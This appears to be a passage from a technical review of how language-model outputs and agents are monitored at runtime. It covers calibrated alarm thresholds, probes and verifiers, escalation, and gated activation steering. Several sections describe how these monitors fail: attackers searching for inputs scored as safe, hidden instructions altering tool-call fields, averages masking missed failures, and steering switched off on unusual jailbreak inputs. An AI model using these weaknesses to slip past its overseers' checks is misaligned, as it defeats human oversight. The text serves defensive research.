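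A sequence triggers an alarm if its lowest score falls below the threshold. Longer answers have more chances of a low score, so a threshold tuned on single steps would produce too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the threshold on whole sequences.

#### Choosing the threshold

Their method, conformal risk control, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate at or below a target ε. To limit missed detections, the deployer collects n₀ unsafe examples and picks the smallest λ that satisfies:

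n₀/(n₀ + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n₀ + 1) ≤ ε

Here R̂(λ) is the share of the unsafe examples that raise no alarm. Choosing the smallest valid λ avoids unnecessary false alarms.

If the monitor misses m examples, the left side equals (m + 1)/(n₀ + 1). The added 1 in the numerator counts the next unsafe answer as a miss, which allows for the small sample. With 100 unsafe examples and a 5% target, (m + 1)/101 must be at most 0.05, so the monitor may miss at most four. To set λ, the deployer finds the lowest score in each example, sorts these scores from highest to lowest, and picks a value just above the fifth.

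With 18 examples, even a monitor that misses none gives 1/19, or 5.3%. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19, the monitor must miss none.

The same method can limit false alarms instead if it uses safe examples and the largest valid λ. With a single threshold, though, lowering one error rate raises the other. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low target for missed detections on mathematics problems, the false alarm rate was high.

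This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. A stricter version keeps the error rate within a target α except with probability δ. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give the minimum number of examples for this type of guarantee:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With 95% confidence, a 5% target requires at least 59 examples and a 1% target requires at least 299. Sadhuka and colleagues apply this calculation to false alarms, where safe examples are plentiful, but it also applies to misses. At one failure per 1,000 queries, finding 59 failures would require labelling about 59,000 random queries. Most deployers would probably use red-team attacks instead, and the guarantee would then cover only failures that resemble those attacks.

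#### How much the monitor detects, and how soon

Schirmer and colleagues compared their threshold with E-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. E-valuator computes how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here p₀ is the probability of these scores in failing runs, and p₁ is their probability in successful runs. If these probabilities were known exactly, raising an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α would keep the false alarm rate at or below α, however long the run lasted. For α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20.

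At each step, a small classifier estimates the run's chance of success, and the software converts this estimate into the ratio. If the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success and 60% of calibration runs succeeded, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, which is too low for an alarm.

On mathematics problems, the single threshold detected wrong solutions roughly as well as E-valuator. It flagged them about halfway through on average, while E-valuator flagged them much later. But these averages include only the wrong solutions each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. Some of the single threshold's speed advantage may therefore not be real.

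The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between these methods. A verifier trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all the answers in one set of harmful answers. Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 0.8 on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the main model's own token probabilities, which need almost no extra computation. They scored each reasoning step by the probability of its least likely token. At a false alarm rate near 0.3, the external verifier caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions and the token probabilities caught about 50%, compared with 30% for flagging answers at random. Even the verifier would be unusable at that rate on the million queries above, because it would raise about 300,000 false alarms.

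### Where the guarantee breaks

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration examples and the live queries are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A new kind of customer, a model update or a changed system prompt can break this assumption. Attackers also break it when they search for inputs that the verifier scores as safe. The calibration labels must also be correct. If a judge model assigned them, the guarantee only limits how often the monitor disagrees with the judge.

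Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use a standard bound on the damage. If P is the calibration distribution and Q the live one, a threshold with an expected error rate of at most α on P has an error rate on Q of at most:

α + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. With α = 1% and a distance of 10%, the error rate could be as high as 11%. Deployers rarely know this distance, so the bound mainly explains why they need to recalibrate on new labelled data.

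Recalibrating a threshold can restore the promised error rate but cause many false alarms. Rahman and colleagues studied agents whose tool calls contain separate fields, such as an email's recipient and body. Their detector flags a field that resembles untrusted text more than the user's request. When the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the untrusted text, the old threshold let hidden instructions change an average of 4.8% of target fields, such as recipients and payment accounts. That exceeded the promised limit of 2%, and the worst case was 60%. Recalibration cut the average to 0.04%, but the detector then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields because the score had lost most of its ability to tell attacks from ordinary text.

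#### Averages that hide rare failures

The guarantee limits the average error rate over all fields, so it can hold even when the system fails on the target fields, which matter most. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 12% of fields were target fields, so a 1% limit allows errors on up to about 8% of them if all the errors fall there. In one of their tests, the overall error rate was 2.9%, well within a 10% limit, yet the system let through every attacked target field.

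Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of field, which fixes this problem when each kind has enough examples. A 1% limit needs at least 99 examples per kind, but their calibration sets had at most 22 fields containing credentials. They had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the pool and not credentials alone. A deployer who wants separate guarantees for each language or type of attack faces the same shortage of data.

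#### How many answers the software must set aside

Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the average error over all answers, α the highest average error allowed among released answers, and M the largest possible error on one answer. If μ is greater than α, the share set aside must be at least:

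(μ − α) / (M − α)

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, the target is 5% among released answers, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The minimum share of answers to withhold is 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. A perfect score would withhold only wrong answers, about 16 in every 100, and release the other 84, of which about four would be wrong. Real scores also withhold some good answers, so they have to withhold more in total. CorrectGuard's checkers, for example, withhold 48% to 62.5% of verdicts to reach 15% risk, where the minimum was roughly 20% to 30%.

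The minimum share of answers that must be set aside is tiny when failures are rare. Reducing a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% requires setting aside at least 0.09% of answers, and the difficulty is finding the right ones. The minimum becomes a serious constraint during an attack or when the system receives queries it handles badly.

Kotte tested such a change by calibrating thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The tasks were finding names in text and answering factual questions, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, so meeting the target would have required setting aside at least 33% to 82% of answers. These changes were severe, so the result does not show that most deployments will break their guarantees.

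Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't help in these transfers, and 14 of 16 again broke the target. But under gradual change, the same method reduced the number of settings that broke the target from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25.

Another monitor met the target in all 16 transfers by withholding answers whenever it lacked evidence that releasing them was safe. But it needs feedback on whether every answer was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on released answers cannot give this guarantee under arbitrary change. A deployer who stops flagged answers should therefore still have some of them labelled, along with a random sample of unflagged ones.

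### From a probe score to an operational claim

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) asks what evidence a deployer needs before relying on a probe's alarms, and separates three claims. The weakest is that the probe can extract the relevant information from the activations. A stronger claim is that it predicts better than a capable monitor that sees the same conversation. The strongest is that alarms at a fixed threshold catch enough failures at an acceptable false alarm rate.

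To make the strongest claim, the deployer must specify eight things in advance. The examples below are for a monitor that checks whether an agent is about to comply with a harmful request.

| Gao's term | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event the score predicts | The agent carries out a harmful request |
| Observability | The information available to a monitor without activations | The full conversation so far |
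| Identity | Which items count as the same case, so that no case is split between training and test data | Rewordings of one request |
| Timing | When the software reads the score | Before each tool call |
| Unit | What counts as one case for false alarms | A whole user task |
| Comparator | The monitor that the probe has to beat | A guard model reading the conversation |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 300 harmless tasks and a 5% limit |
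| Cost | Delay, computing, review time and lost work | Two minutes of review per alarm |

For agents, a monitor's false positive rate can be much higher per task than per tool call. If the rate is 5% at each tool call and a harmless task involves ten calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming the calls are independent. With 20 calls it is 64%.

#### High AUROC, few useful alarms

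Gao applied these requirements to four tasks. The table gives the AUROC and the share of positive cases caught at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5% and 10%. The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with text, and the other two use activations alone.

| Task | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
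| Predicting a refusal | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey injected instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Predicting that a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

In the third row, the monitor caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. This is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose every failure scores higher than 92% of harmless cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless cases misses every failure. The units in Gao's test also differed, because the AUROC compared single attempts while the alarm threshold had to allow for ten attempts at each case.

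Other monitors on the same task exceeded their false alarm limit. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0%, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Adding activations to the text-based monitor did not help. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor caught two of the 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one.

The web agent test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false positive rate to 10% or the 59 needed for 5%. No threshold was valid, so the monitor raised no alarms. A dashboard would show a false positive rate of zero, which an operator could easily mistake for success.

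None of the four tasks supported the strongest claim, although activations clearly improved detection on the first two. These results are limited evidence against activation monitors in general, because the two agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and had fewer cases than Gao planned. Gao also did not measure the cost of human review or blocked work, and a deployer would need those figures to make the final decision.

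### What to do when the alarm goes off

A response that is sensible when most alarms are real can do more harm than good when 2% of them are.

| Response | Added delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | None | Every false alarm loses a useful answer |
| Retry | About one more answer | Computing, and the failure may recur |
| Strengthen the intervention | One or more partial or full answers | Computing, and the answer may get worse |
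| Escalate to a larger model | One more model call | Computing, and the two models may share errors |
| Escalate to a person | Minutes to hours | Staff time and privacy |

Stopping is the quickest response, and it also saves computing. On one dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens by ending runs that seemed likely to fail. But in the million-query example, stopping every flagged answer would block 49,950 good answers to prevent 930 failures.

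Retrying helps when failures are partly random. If an intervention fails on a query 30% of the time, two independent attempts both fail only 9% of the time, but if a jailbreak succeeds 98% of the time, both attempts fail 96% of the time. Adding a warning before the retry may help, though models often broke the same rule again after a correct warning about the system prompt.

#### Strengthening the intervention

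Fan and colleagues found that the range of effective strengths differs between traits, so it is safer to increase the strength in small steps. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether a request is about shutting the model down. If it is, the software tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough.

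Strengthening the intervention may also help least with confident errors, which matter most. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards admitting they did not know an answer. Steering raised the rate of such admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model was wrong and uncertain, but by only 2 to 5 points when it was wrong and confident.

In some cases no steering strength works. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested 29 steering configurations on a type of error that a probe could detect with 71.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. None corrected the errors. The same probe helped somewhat in deciding which answers to withhold. Its AUROC of 0.61 indicates a weak signal, but it did better than the five other uncertainty measures in the comparison.

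#### Asking a larger model or a person

Escalation makes false alarms from the first monitor less harmful because a harmless query is checked again instead of refused, so the deployer can set a more sensitive first threshold. The first monitor can still account for most of the compute because it reads all the traffic. In one version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues used a first classifier about a third the size of the second, and it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

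*CT0* (2026) tests a two-stage screen for harmful requests on a jailbreak benchmark. The first classifier scores each request in 8 milliseconds and refers those with uncertain scores, between 0.3 and 0.7, to a slower model that writes out its judgement. The slower model ran on about a third of requests. Together they caught 94.4% of harmful requests and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. On a smaller sample, the slower model alone caught 96.7% at the same false positive rate, so the main benefit of combining them was running the slower model less often.

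The combination's precision was 98.4%, but only because there were about ten harmful requests for each harmless one. With one harmful request per 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.6%.

Human review is practical only after other checks have removed most false alarms. At two minutes each, the 50,880 alarms from the single monitor would take about 1,700 hours to review. The roughly 1,340 that remain after an independent second check would take about 45 hours. If the two monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, more would remain after the second check, and reviewing them would take about 260 hours. A person also responds too slowly for an ordinary chat, so human review mainly suits actions that can wait, such as a large payment.

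### Steering only when it is likely to help

A deployer can also prevent some failures by not steering in the first place. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method called MERA that decides for each activation whether to steer and how strongly. It trains a probe with weights w to predict the model's error from an activation h. If the predicted error, w·h, is at or below a threshold τ, MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that lowers the predicted error to τ:

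v = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), h = (0.5, 0.5) and τ = 0.4. The predicted error is 0.7, so MERA adds −0.3w, or (−0.18, −0.24). The new activation is (0.32, 0.26), which has a predicted error of 0.4. If the predicted error had been 0.3, MERA would have added nothing.

A lower predicted error doesn't guarantee a better answer, so MERA also tests whether steering helps on the task as a whole. It tries K thresholds on N labelled examples and accepts one only if accuracy rises by more than:

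b = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

Hedström and colleagues used K = 10 and δ = 0.01, where δ limits the chance of accepting a threshold that does not really help. Accuracy then has to rise by more than 11 percentage points with 300 examples, or more than 3.6 points with 3,000. If no threshold passes, MERA does not steer on that task.

The MERA paper reports tests on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using five classification tasks that include spam detection and multiple-choice questions. In the best cases, MERA closed 87% of the gap between the unsteered model's accuracy and perfect accuracy. On professional-level questions, it changed nothing for five of the six models. The largest loss it caused was about 1%.

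This caution can also prevent useful steering. On spam detection with a small Llama model, Hedström and colleagues steered at a fixed strength along the weights of another probe. Steering closed 88% of the gap to perfect accuracy when they read the model's answer at the end of the prompt, but reduced accuracy to zero when they read it at the first valid label in the generated text. With MERA's safeguards added, the software didn't steer in either case, so it avoided the drop but also gave up the improvement.

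*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA was designed for tasks with known right answers and does not directly address free text. To use it for safety, a deployer would need labels for harmful and harmless behaviour and a test of whether steered answers still make sense.

Gating steering with a probe has also helped in free-form answers to factual questions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering only when a probe triggered it turned more uncertain errors into admissions of ignorance than steering every time, with the same harm on other questions. The improvements were 29 percentage points with the probe and 25 without it on Llama, 25 and 12 on Qwen, and 17 and 15 on Gemma.

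Not steering is a reasonable fallback only if the unsteered answer is acceptable. A spam classifier can fall back on its original label, but a model that needs steering to refuse dangerous requests would answer without that protection. In that case, a decision not to steer should trigger another response, such as refusing the request or passing it to a larger model.

Attackers might also exploit the rule that turns steering off. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering on prompts that differ from its reference data and disables it on the most unusual ones. This avoids pushing the model in a direction that may not suit the input. But jailbreaks are often unusual, so this rule could turn off a safety vector during an attack.
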